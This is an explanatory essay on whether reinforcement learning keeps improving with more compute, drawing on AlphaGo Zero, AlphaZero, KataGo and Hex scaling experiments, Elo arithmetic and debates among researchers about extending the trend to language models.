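# Does reinforcement learning keep improving with more compute? Evidence from Go, other games and language models

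## What does it mean for reinforcement learning to keep improving with compute?

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring the result and making well-scored behaviour more likely. Its best-known successes are in games. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, then one of the top professional players of the board game Go, by four games to one. AlphaGo's successors became much stronger with further training. AI developers now also use RL on large language models, which write text and code on request. Some researchers and executives expect these models to improve as the Go programs did, and to keep improving as long as developers spend more on computation.

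That expectation combines a claim about the history of Go programs with a claim about machine learning in general. People disagree about it partly because they mean different things by "keep improving".

### The training loop and self-play

RL trains a policy, a rule that maps a situation to probabilities over actions. In current systems the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. In Go the situation is the position on the board and the actions are the legal moves. The policy draws a move from its probabilities, the position changes, and the policy draws again. At some point the policy receives a reward, which is a number measuring how good the result was. The training algorithm then updates the network's numbers so that actions followed by more reward than usual become more probable and actions followed by less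 become less probable. The process repeats with the updated policy.

Suppose a policy attempts a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. A common kind of update raises or lowers the probability of every action in an attempt in proportion to that difference. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every difference is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

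Go fits this loop well. Dean (2026) points out in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that the game has deterministic rules and a single reward at the end, a win or a loss. A computer can therefore play and grade any number of games without human help.

A system learning to play a game still needs an opponent. In self-play, it plays against a current or earlier copy of itself. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) describes how DeepMind used self-play to train a Go program that had never seen a human game. The network began with random moves. During each game, a search algorithm used the network to look ahead and chose better moves than the network's first guesses. DeepMind then trained the network to predict those moves and the eventual winner, put the improved network back into the search, and repeated the cycle. Each round made the program slightly stronger, which gave the next round better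 games to learn from. An equal opponent also keeps wins and losses roughly balanced, so the policy rarely gets all wins or all losses, from which it would learn nothing.

### Reinforcement learning on language models

A language model goes through two main stages of training. In pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large collection of documents, which produces the base model. In the second stage, RL, the situation is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and each action is one more token. A complete attempt, from the prompt to the score, is called a rollout.

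For some prompts, a program can compute the score by comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or by running the model's code against a set of tests. Researchers call this a verifiable reward. For prompts without such a check, developers rely on human preferences or on a second model trained to imitate them.

The language model starts with a great deal of human knowledge, while AlphaGo Zero started from random moves. AlphaGo Zero also played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. Mathematics problems do not get harder as the language model improves, so somebody has to supply harder ones.

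### Training compute and test-time compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used in training, including those that generate experience. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, a Google DeepMind study, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) calculate it by multiplying the number of operations per observation, which depends on network size, by the number of observations in training. The same amount of compute can therefore train a large network on little experience or a small network on much more. Researchers try several network sizes to find the best result for each amount of compute. The line through these best results is the compute frontier. One network's performance may level off during a run while the frontier keeps rising, because a larger network would have done better with the additional compute.

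Test-time compute is the computation used when someone runs the finished system. A Go program uses it to search through possible continuations before each move, and a language model uses it to write out long reasoning before it answers. In language models, it is easy to confuse with training compute, because RL tends to teach a model to make good use of longer reasoning. *How Well Does RL Scale?*, an October 2025 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, attributes most of the gain in the first reasoning models to this longer reasoning. A fair measurement of what RL training itself contributes has to keep the length of the reasoning fixed.

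### Measuring strength with Elo ratings

Improvement in a game needs a scale, and the usual one is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. Only differences between ratings have a meaning. If one player's rating is d points above another's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. For a lead of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and 1/1.316 is 0.76: the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 400 points gives 0.91.

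In the Elo formula, the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's is 10^(d/400), so every 400 points of rating difference multiply the odds by ten. Elo can therefore keep rising after matches against a weaker opponent have stopped measuring improvement. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. No later program could improve on that score, so only games against stronger opponents could show further progress.

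Zheng and colleagues applied the idea to two single-player video games, Starpilot and Craftax. They ran every trained agent on the same 1,024 test levels, counted the higher scorer on each level as the winner, and computed ratings from the results. The best agents gained about 241 points in Starpilot and about 224 in Craftax for each tenfold increase in training compute. By the rating formula, a 241-point lead gives an agent an expected score of 0.80 against one trained with a tenth of the compute.

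The finding depended on how performance was measured. When Zheng and colleagues analysed the same agents using average game score instead of Elo, a straight line extrapolated poorly in Starpilot and did not fit even the existing data in Craftax. A claim that RL improves smoothly with compute is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the measure.

### Three shapes of return

Log-linear growth means that each tenfold increase in compute brings the same gain. It appears as a straight line on a chart whose horizontal axis marks powers of ten. The growth has no upper limit, but each further gain costs more. If a $1 million training run produces a certain gain, a second gain of the same size needs a $10 million run, and a fourth needs a $1 billion run.

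In a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies a quantity by the same factor. The quantity is often an error, such as the share of problems that a model fails. If tenfold compute cuts the error by 30 per cent, the next tenfold cuts what remains by 30 per cent, and so on towards zero. In pre-training, the error in predicting the next token follows a curve of this type. A fixed Elo gain per tenfold increase in compute can also be described as a power law in the odds of winning, because Elo is a logarithmic scale. For example, a gain of 241 Elo points per tenfold increase means that the odds grow roughly as compute to the power 0.6.

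A saturating curve rises and then levels off at a ceiling, usually written as A in fitted formulas. Plotted against the logarithm of compute, it often looks like a stretched S with a nearly straight middle.

These shapes can be almost impossible to tell apart over a short range. For example, a model might solve 33 per cent of test problems at some level of RL compute and 66 per cent at a hundred times that level. Ord reads roughly these figures from the chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. The table shows one curve of each shape passing through both points. The 75 per cent ceiling in the last column is arbitrary.

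| RL compute (first point = 1) | Log-linear | Power law in the error | Saturating at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 10 | 50% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| 1,000 | 83% | 76% | 72% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 83% | 74% |

Between the two measured points, the curves differ by at most three or four percentage points, or about one question on a 30-question test. After a further hundredfold increase in compute, they differ by 25 percentage points. The log-linear curve also cannot hold for long, because another tenfold increase would take it past 100 per cent. Ord likewise describes OpenAI's nearly straight line as "presumably the central part of a larger S-curve".

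For the video games, Zheng and colleagues fitted their lines to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, then tested them at larger budgets. At 10^18, the prediction was slightly too high for one game and slightly too low for the other. At 10^19, a hundred times the largest fitted budget, both agents were about 80 points weaker than predicted, so an agent of the predicted strength would have scored about 61 per cent against the real one. The line may be starting to bend, or the shortfall may reflect the method, because at the largest budget the team trained only one network size per game, chosen in advance. Results at one more budget level would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

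### What can end the gains

A system can no longer improve once it performs its task perfectly, which means scoring 100 per cent on a test or, in a game, playing in a way that no opponent can improve upon. This is the least worrying way for progress to end, and researchers can remedy it by setting a harder task.

A training setup can also keep performance below what the task allows, however long training lasts. The limit may come from the network, the base model (if there is one), the update algorithm, the reward or the collection of training tasks. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of RL as a field, argue that rewards based on human judgement of an action, made before anyone sees its consequences, usually lead to "an impenetrable ceiling on the agent's performance", because the agent cannot discover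 a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

The base model may also impose a ceiling. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra discussed this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in the episode *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (2026). According to a Chinese-language summary by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge holds that endless training on one base model approaches saturation, so developers go back and train new base models. Patel's subtitle for the episode is "We're nowhere near the ceiling," which is compatible with Millidge's view if the subtitle refers to the whole field and Millidge to a single setup.

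The last limit is the budget, which is reached when more compute would still improve performance but nobody can or will pay for it. With log-linear returns, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying compute by the same factor, so this limit arrives sooner than the phrase "keeps improving" suggests. Ord believes that RL on language models is already close to it.

A performance curve can flatten because the training setup has reached its limit or because the system already performs the task perfectly. If changing the setup, such as by using a larger network or a better reward, raises the score, the task still left room for improvement. In Craftax, the largest run scored 54.0 per cent on the benchmark, so near-perfect performance cannot explain why it fell below the predicted line.

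The claim that RL improves "until compute limits" means that only the compute budget stops further improvement. This is a strong claim about one fixed setup, and a single flat curve would refute it. It is much easier to defend for a succession of setups, each with a new base model and new tasks. But then the gains don't come from compute alone, and the claim also depends on people continuing to find better setups.

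### The argument from Go

The inference from Go to language models has the following premises and conclusion. Each premise is listed with the evidence that can test it.

1. Playing strength in Go rose steadily as training compute grew by orders of magnitude. The training curves of Go programs test this, as do controlled experiments on smaller board games.
2. Where the gains in Go stopped, developers had chosen to stop, and training had reached neither perfect play nor a ceiling. The histories of the individual runs bear on this, and so do attempts to train away known weaknesses of strong Go programs.
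3. The gains came from the general procedure of acting, scoring and updating, and did not depend on features peculiar to Go. Results from other games test this, together with comparisons between tasks with quick, exact rewards and tasks with slow or vague ones.
4. RL on language models works in the same way, with the same room to climb. The relevant evidence is the measured relation between RL compute and performance, along with experiments on whether RL gives a model abilities that its base model lacked.
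5. Developers can go on supplying tasks that are hard enough and correctly scored, as self-play supplied opponents. Estimates of the stock of training tasks, and of the cost of making more, test this.

Conclusion: language models trained with RL will keep improving until compute limits.

A reader can accept all the evidence from Go and still reject the conclusion, since even a perfect record in one game would not establish that the cause of the improvement applies beyond Go or that the supply of tasks for language models will last. The conclusion also covers only the kinds of task on which developers train. The claim that models will improve at most work people care about also requires skill to carry over from trained tasks to untrained ones. Go provides no evidence of this, because AlphaGo Zero only had to play Go.

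### Who argues from the precedent and who doubts it

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, from early 2026, Patel asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, what the scaling hypothesis amounts to now that developers put so much effort into RL. Amodei said, "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training." He said that performance on mathematics contests is log-linear in training time and that Anthropic finds this on "a wide variety of RL tasks". He also referred to a document he wrote in 2017, "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", and named AlphaGo and OpenAI's program for the video game Dota among the work on RL scaling of that period.

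His hypothesis requires more than compute. The 2017 list has seven items, including the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, and an objective that can keep scaling. He expects RL to generalise once developers train on a broad enough range of tasks, as he says pre-training did when it moved from a narrow collection of texts to a general sample of the internet. His prediction therefore depends on the supply of tasks and on transfer between them, as well as on compute. He is most confident about tasks that a program can verify, and he keeps "a little bit of uncertainty" about work such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

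Patel objected that pre-training had well-known public trends over many orders of magnitude, while for RL "there's no publicly known scaling law". The objection is weaker now, since Zheng and colleagues cite three papers from 2026 that look for such laws in language models. It still applies to Amodei's evidence, because he gave no published curves to support his remark about a wide variety of tasks. Zheng and colleagues also found that a smaller network could temporarily overtake a larger one in Craftax as compute rose, and they "argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments".

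Silver and Sutton, the people closest to the Go programs, draw a different lesson from them, which is that success in games did not transfer to real-world problems by itself. They credit AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess, with "impressive and potentially unlimited scalability" in network size, experience and thinking time. But they write that agents of this type "did not leap the gap" from simulation, with its closed problems and exact rewards, to open-ended problems in reality. They propose letting agents learn from long streams of interaction with the world, scored by measured consequences such as exam results or the strength of a material. They count recent RL on mathematics as a possible beginning of this approach.

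Both men have since founded companies based on that view. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind AI researcher David Silver leaves to found AI startup* (2026). The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that he considers language models fundamentally limited because they build on human knowledge. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed go further in Sequoia Capital's podcast episode *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They argue that the world is far more complex than any simulator, so an agent has to keep learning after its release, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, the argument is weakest on the supply of realistic tasks, which more compute would not fix.

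Other doubts concern the size of the gains. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that the age of scaling was giving way to an age of research. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) reports his view that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what models can do. Ord accepts that RL has taken systems past human level before, but argues that on language models it takes too much compute for each unit of improvement. Both arguments would hold even if performance never reached a ceiling, provided it rose only slowly with the logarithm of compute.

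In the September 2026 conversation, Patel asked why the world might still lack superintelligence in 2036. Millidge answered that models might become extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or an environment, yet still face a persistent gap between simulated tasks and real ones. He thought this failure of transfer unlikely, because RL already shows some generalisation in practice. O'Neill answered that nobody knows how far the present combination of network design and RL is from the best learner that a chip could run.

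## How far did Go programs improve with training, and why did the runs stop?

The best-known evidence for the argument from Go comes from two training runs of DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, both of which started from random play. The first lasted 3 days. The second lasted 40 days, used a network twice as deep, and produced a version that beat every earlier Go program.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search

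*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes a single neural network that takes the current position and the seven before it as input. It outputs a probability for each possible move and a value, which estimates who will win.

The search that AlphaGo Zero runs before each move is a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations in 1,600 short simulations. Each simulation follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search adds the estimate to the running average of every move along the line. At each step, the simulation takes the move with the highest

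Q + c × P × √N_total / (1 + N),

where Q is the average value found behind the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, N is the number of times the search has tried it, N_total is the number of tries for all moves in that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates highly, but it shrinks with every try. A move therefore keeps attracting simulations only if the positions behind it turn out well.

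The program chooses its move from the final visit counts, so it can play a different move from the one the network rated most likely. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 40 per cent and move B 10 per cent, and the search ends with 500 visits to A, 900 to B and 200 to other moves. In the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picks a move at random in proportion to the visits, so it plays B with probability 56 per cent and A with 31 per cent. After that, it always plays the most visited move.

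Silver and colleagues stored each position together with the search's probabilities, π, and the eventual result, z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They then adjusted the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the network's value v towards the actual result. The second pulls its move probabilities p towards those of the search. After every 1,000 updates, the new network played 400 games against the best one so far and took over self-play only if it won more than 55 per cent.

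The simple update described earlier makes every move in a won game more likely, including the bad ones. A long game's single result carries little information about any one move. For each position, AlphaGo Zero's search uses about 1,600 network evaluations to produce a separate correction, which the program trains on.

The loop can start from random play because the rules of Go determine a winner however badly both sides play. Near the end of a game, some simulations reach finished positions, which the search scores with the rules instead of the network. The search can therefore find good late moves even when the network is untrained. Once the network has learned to evaluate late positions accurately, searches from slightly earlier positions can rely on those evaluations, and the network can gradually learn to evaluate positions closer to the opening. Silver and colleagues also added random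 noise to the network's probabilities so that the search would sometimes try moves the network had rated as unlikely.

After 3 hours of the first run, the program greedily captured stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, it handled territory and the survival of groups of stones, and by 70 hours it played balanced games with several battles at once. It learned "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in training.

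### The two AlphaGo Zero runs

The first run used a network of 20 blocks (pairs of layers) and generated 4.9 million games in about 3 days. After 36 hours, it overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and colleagues report that strength rose smoothly, without the oscillations or sudden forgetting expected from earlier work on self-play. They also trained an identical network to imitate human players. That network was stronger at first, but the self-taught program defeated it within 24 hours of training.

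The second run used 40 blocks and generated 29 million games in about 40 days. Silver and colleagues rated the result in a tournament at 5 seconds per move:

| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Fan beat the European champion in 2015. AlphaGo Master, which started from human games but otherwise used much the same method as AlphaGo Zero, won 60 online games against top professionals without a loss. AlphaGo Zero's Elo rating was 327 points higher than AlphaGo Master's, which corresponds to an expected score of 87 per cent. AlphaGo Zero won their 100-game match by 89 to 11.

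Progress was fast at first and then much slower. The smaller network went from random play to AlphaGo Lee's level in 36 hours. The larger one was about 1,450 Elo points above that level after 40 days of training.

The published settings allow a rough estimate of the compute used in both runs. Evaluating one position takes about 16 billion operations with the smaller network and 33 billion with the larger one. At 1,600 evaluations per move and an assumed 200 moves per game, self-play used about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP in the first run and 3 × 10^23 in the second. Updating the networks added less than 1 per cent. These totals are probably somewhat high because the program reused part of each search for the next move, but the ratio between the runs, about 12, is more reliable.

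The published results don't show how much the second run gained from using twelve times the compute. Only the 40-day version took part in the rating tournament, so there is no comparable rating for the 3-day version. DeepMind also changed the network size along with the training length, retuned the search settings and added a table that lets the search reuse evaluations when different move orders lead to the same position. Separating the effects of network size and training time requires controlled experiments, such as those on the smaller board game Hex.

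### How much of the strength came from search

Without search, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055. Five seconds of search per move added 2,130 points. Under the rating formula, the network alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. A large part of AlphaGo Zero's playing strength therefore came from test-time compute.

Training still mattered a great deal, because search depends on the quality of the judgement that guides it. According to the chart that Silver and Hassabis published, Crazy Stone, an older program that combined tree search with hand-written Go knowledge, had a rating of about 1,900. AlphaGo Zero's network, without any search, was rated more than 1,000 points higher, close to AlphaGo Fan, which ran its search on 176 graphics processors (GPUs).

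Larger searches cannot explain the improvement between versions either. AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were far stronger than AlphaGo Lee, even though each played on a single machine with 4 of Google's TPU chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

### AlphaZero, and why DeepMind stopped

DeepMind next applied AlphaZero, a more general version of the method, to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero trained on Go for 34 hours and 21 million games. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 8 hours and then beat the 3-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 Elo points.

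AlphaZero played more than four times as many training games as its opponent had, but with half as many simulations per move, so it used about twice the self-play compute. The 70 points are a poor estimate of the value of doubling compute, however, because AlphaZero also trained without the rotated and reflected board positions that had multiplied AlphaGo Zero's training data by eight. DeepMind did not report a match against the stronger 40-day version.

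Neither paper gives a plateau as the reason for stopping, and the AlphaGo Zero paper gives no reason at all. AlphaZero trained for 700,000 updates in each of its three games, which suggests that DeepMind fixed the number in advance. In a footnote, the AlphaZero team write that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero ultimately trained for about 100 times as long, and add "we do not reproduce that effort here". They evidently thought further training was possible but not worth the effort for their purpose.

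This supports the view that DeepMind chose to stop, but it does not show how much improvement was left. DeepMind may have stopped because it had proved its point, because the gains had become small, or both. KataGo shows what happens when training goes on for much longer, and its developer published ratings and settings in far more detail.

### KataGo reached the same strength with far less compute

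David Wu developed KataGo, an open-source Go program, at the trading firm Jane Street. It also starts from random play and learns by self-play with tree search. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero. ELF had trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. KataGo became slightly stronger than ELF after 19 days on about 27 GPUs of the same type, winning 239 of 400 games at equal search. Wu estimates that KataGo needed about 50 times less computation.

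He then removed one group of improvements at a time from short training runs and measured how much longer KataGo took to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | What it does | Increase in training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search | Plays most moves after a quick search and trains only on those with a full one, so more games finish for the same compute | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration with pruning | Makes the search examine unusual moves properly, then removes the extra visits from the training target | 1.25× |
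| Global pooling | Gives each part of the network a summary of the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | Adds a second thing to learn from each position | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | Trains the network on who ends up with each point of the board and by how much the game is won | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | Supplies facts such as which stones a ladder can capture | 1.55× |

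Ownership prediction shows how a better training signal can replace compute. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the final result doesn't show where the mistake was. When the network also has to predict who will own each point, its largest errors appear in that corner, so training can correct the misjudgment there. Much of this depends on Go, where the result is a sum over the points on the board.

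The six factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu thinks the short experiments understate the savings, because the benefits of several improvements were still growing when he stopped the experiments. He attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering. The factor of 50 rests on a measure of self-play computation that he calls crude, so it is best read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

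AlphaGo Zero also benefited from better design. When Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same set of games, replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a newer one added over 600 Elo points, and merging AlphaGo Lee's two networks into one added around 600 more. Together, these gains are similar in size to the whole gap between AlphaGo Lee and the 40-day AlphaGo Zero. On a chart of successive Go programs' strength against their compute, such improvements would look like the effect of compute.

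Wu later improved KataGo's search without retraining the network, and announced a gain of about 75 Elo points in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*. KataGo's *Releases* page describes a further change that merges different sequences of moves that lead to the same position. It lists the gain as between zero and nearly 100 Elo points, depending on the hardware and settings.

The main runs compare as follows. The FLOP figures use the method and assumptions given above for AlphaGo Zero. TPU-years and GPU-years are not directly comparable.

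| Run | Final network | Length | Self-play compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, first run | 20 blocks | 3 days | about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP |
| AlphaGo Zero, second run | 40 blocks | 40 days | about 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| AlphaZero in Go, 2017 preprint | 20 blocks | 34 hours | about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 19 TPU-years |
| ELF OpenGo | 20 blocks | 13–14 days | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, 2019 | 20 blocks | 19 days | 1.4 GPU-years |
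| KataGo, 2020 | 40 blocks | 157 days | about 18 GPU-years |

For the AlphaZero run in the later journal version of the paper, Wu gives a larger figure of 41 TPU-years.

### What happened when KataGo kept training

KataGo's 2020 run comes closest to isolating the effect of additional compute, because the project made only small adjustments during the first 117 days, such as moving to larger networks on a schedule. KataGo's history of its runs lists ratings, on the project's own scale, for dozens of networks, all playing with 1,200 simulations per move. The GPU-days below are calculated from the number of GPUs in use during each phase.

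| Day | Network | GPU-days so far | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 6 blocks | 20 | −1,184 |
| 7.5 | 15 blocks | 210 | 512 |
| 15.5 | 20 blocks | 450 | 959 |
| 38.5 | 20 blocks | 1,280 | 1,293 |
| 78 | 40 blocks | 3,100 | 1,554 |
| 117 | 40 blocks | 4,900 | 1,687 |
| 145.5 | 40 blocks | 6,200 | 1,690 |
| 157 | 40 blocks | 6,700 | 1,919 |

Between day 0.75 and day 7.5, GPU time grew tenfold and KataGo gained about 1,700 points. Between day 15.5 and day 117, GPU time grew elevenfold and KataGo gained about 730 points. The later gain is still large, but it is less than half the earlier one, so growth was slower than log-linear. Some of the later gain reflects test-time compute, because each simulation takes more compute with a larger network.

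The network's size also limited progress. After day 38.5, larger networks took over self-play, but the project kept training the 20-block network too. Between about day 92 and day 117, the 20-block network gained 16 points, while the 40-block network gained 74 points in the last 21 days of that period. The 20-block network's curve had nearly levelled off, but the compute frontier, which is the best strength reachable with a given amount of compute at any network size, was still rising.

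In the four weeks after day 117, the 40-block network's rating rose by only 3 points. The project then reduced the learning rate, which sets how much each update changes the network, and the rating rose by 229 points in under two weeks, so the network had not yet reached its ceiling. The developers had also been experimenting with outside data during this period, but they attribute the large gains to the lower learning rate. When the learning rate is high, each update changes the network too much for it to settle on precise values. Lowering the rate brings out strength that earlier training made possible, so developers usually do it near the end of a run and can't repeat the gain indefinitely.

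This makes any flat curve harder to interpret, including those of AlphaGo Zero. The program's learning rate reached its lowest setting after 600,000 updates. In the 3-day run, this happened with only a seventh of training left, so the strength measured at the end includes a recent gain from the last reduction. In the 40-day run, it happened about a fifth of the way through, so any improvement during the remaining month had to come from something other than a further reduction.

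KataGo's early runs also ended by choice. In 2019, Wu lowered the learning rate a day and a half before the end "to maximize final strength", which makes sense only if he had already planned to stop. The 2020 run ended after its final learning-rate reductions, but the project resumed training from its best networks that November on volunteers' computers. By 2022, KataGo's latest networks had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). That is about 29 times as much as the 2019 run.

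KataGo's public run is still going. By autumn 2026, its training site listed 73.6 million games from 1,271 contributors. In the most recent week, 44 contributors uploaded 35.7 million positions, about three times the run's weekly average.

Ratings in the public run have continued to rise, though the evidence is less precise. A user in the forum thread *KataGo Distributed Training and new networks* reported a rating of about 13,227 for what was then the strongest 40-block network. A later network with a newer design was rated 13,489, about 260 points higher. The difference is approximate because the 40-block network's rating had just fallen after new test games, and it reflects both more training and a better network. These ratings also can't be compared with AlphaGo Zero's 5,185, because DeepMind tied its scale to games against humans to avoid the unrealistically high ratings that self-play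 alone produces.

### How far the programs are from perfect play

Nobody has solved Go on the full 19-by-19 board, so nobody knows what rating a perfect player would have. When a later program clearly beats an earlier one at equal search, the result shows that the earlier program made mistakes, but not how many the later one still makes.

Programs can solve some Go endgames exactly. When most of the board is settled and the remaining fights do not affect one another, a program can solve each fight separately and combine the results. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) used such a solver to check KataGo's moves. Its hardest problems were 22 constructed endgames in which White can win by half a point with correct play, and usually only one or two moves keep the win.

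They tested the network rated 13,489 and a much weaker one from the same public run, rated 7,098. Without search, the weaker network found a correct move in 40 per cent of the problems and the stronger one in 58 per cent. With 100 simulations, the figures were 44 and 74 per cent. The stronger network's advantage of nearly 6,400 rating points means it would almost certainly win any game between the two, but without search it solved only about four more problems.

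More search did not close the gap. When Husna and Müller raised the limit from 100 to 102,400 simulations, the strong network's success rate rose and then fell. In one problem with a single winning move, nearly all simulations after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. The problems often have long corridors of similar value, and the network had not learned to rank the moves in them correctly.

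KataGo did better on positions taken from perfectly played endgames, which get easier as fewer points remain open. When it played the solver from these positions, using 500 simulations per move, it kept its winning position in 90.8 per cent of games. It won every game from a second, easier set of positions.

These endgames were chosen because half a point decides the game and the right move is hard to recognise, so the error rates don't carry over to ordinary games. Even so, a program far stronger than any human still misplays positions that an exact method can solve. Opponents trained specifically to beat KataGo have exposed larger weaknesses.

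On the 9-by-9 board, the programs may be much closer to perfect play. In May 2020, KataGo topped a public ranking of Go programs on that board. Against the strongest few opponents, it won close to half of its games, lost only one and drew the rest. Draws should be common when both sides rarely make a decisive mistake. But a version that KataGo's developers had set to play more aggressively won more than half of its games against the same opponents, but also lost a few, so those opponents were still making errors that a different style could exploit.

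## What rule links playing strength to training compute in board games?

DeepMind's two AlphaGo Zero runs differed in both network size and training length, so comparing them can't separate the two effects, and nobody knows how strong a perfect Go player would be. Smaller games avoid both problems because researchers can train hundreds of networks on ordinary graphics cards and compare them with a program that plays perfectly.

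### Jones's experiments on Hex

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board. The first to connect their two sides of the board wins, and a draw is impossible. The rules are the same on a board of any size, so Jones could make the game harder just by enlarging the board.

He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3-by-3 to 9-by-9. The smallest network had one layer with a single neuron, and the largest had eight layers of 1,024 neurons. He saved 2,800 snapshots of the networks during training, spaced so that each had used a fixed multiple of the compute of the one before it in the same run. He then played snapshots against each other in matches of 1,024 games, about 700 million games in all, and calculated Elo ratings from the results. Training took about 500 GPU-hours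 and the matches another 100.

The program MoHex can play Hex perfectly on boards up to 9-by-9. Jones fixed its rating at zero, so a negative rating shows how far an agent falls short of perfect play. Black always wins when both sides play perfectly (*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, 2022, a later study of Jones's agents), so Jones had each pair of agents play both colours. Two perfect players would then win one game each. His best agents played as well as MoHex.

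### Single runs flatten while the frontier rises

In every run, strength followed a rough S-curve, starting at the level of random play, climbing, and then levelling off. The compute frontier, which is the best strength any snapshot reached with a given amount of compute, kept rising until it reached perfect play, because larger networks surpassed smaller ones whose strength had levelled off.

Jones described the frontier on each board with a flat stretch at random play, a straight incline, and a second flat stretch at zero. The incline follows

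Elo = 510 × log10(FLOP) − 430 × b − 4,400,

where b is the length of the board's side. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 500 points, whatever the size of the board.

The difference between the single runs and the frontier is the main result on whether RL keeps improving. A small network's curve flattened because that network had reached its limit, as KataGo's 20-block network did. Someone who had trained only one small network might have mistaken this for the limit of the method.

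Jones also looked for sudden jumps in strength, which might have meant that the network had discovered a key idea. He found none, but cautioned that the smooth improvement could be specific to Hex and its simple rules.

KataGo improved less steadily, with later increases in compute bringing smaller gains than earlier ones. It followed a single schedule of network sizes, so for part of the run it may have been weaker than the best player that could be trained with the same compute. Even the best possible players may also gain less from added compute as it grows in Go, unlike in Hex on small boards. Telling these explanations apart would take many Go runs with networks of different sizes.

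### The random-number model

Jones noticed that an agent with twice its opponent's training compute wins roughly two games in three. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out to him that the same is true of a simple contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins.

Suppose one player draws 20 numbers and the other draws 10. Each of the 30 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the player with 20 wins with probability 20/30, or two thirds. In general, a player with compute C₁ beats a player with compute C₂ with probability

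C₁ / (C₁ + C₂),

which means that the odds of winning equal the ratio of their compute. With ten times the compute, the odds are ten to one, and on the Elo scale that is a lead of 400 points.

The measured slope in Hex is somewhat steeper, at 500 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Doubling the compute therefore adds 500 × log10(2), or about 151 points. By the Elo formula, that lead gives an expected score of 70 per cent, compared with 67 per cent in the random-number model. The difference grows with the compute ratio. A Hex agent with ten times its opponent's compute is favoured to win by about 18 to one.

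Jones suggested that each Hex agent might have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its compute, with the agent that chooses the better strategy winning. He said this might be a coincidence and hoped someone would test it in other games.

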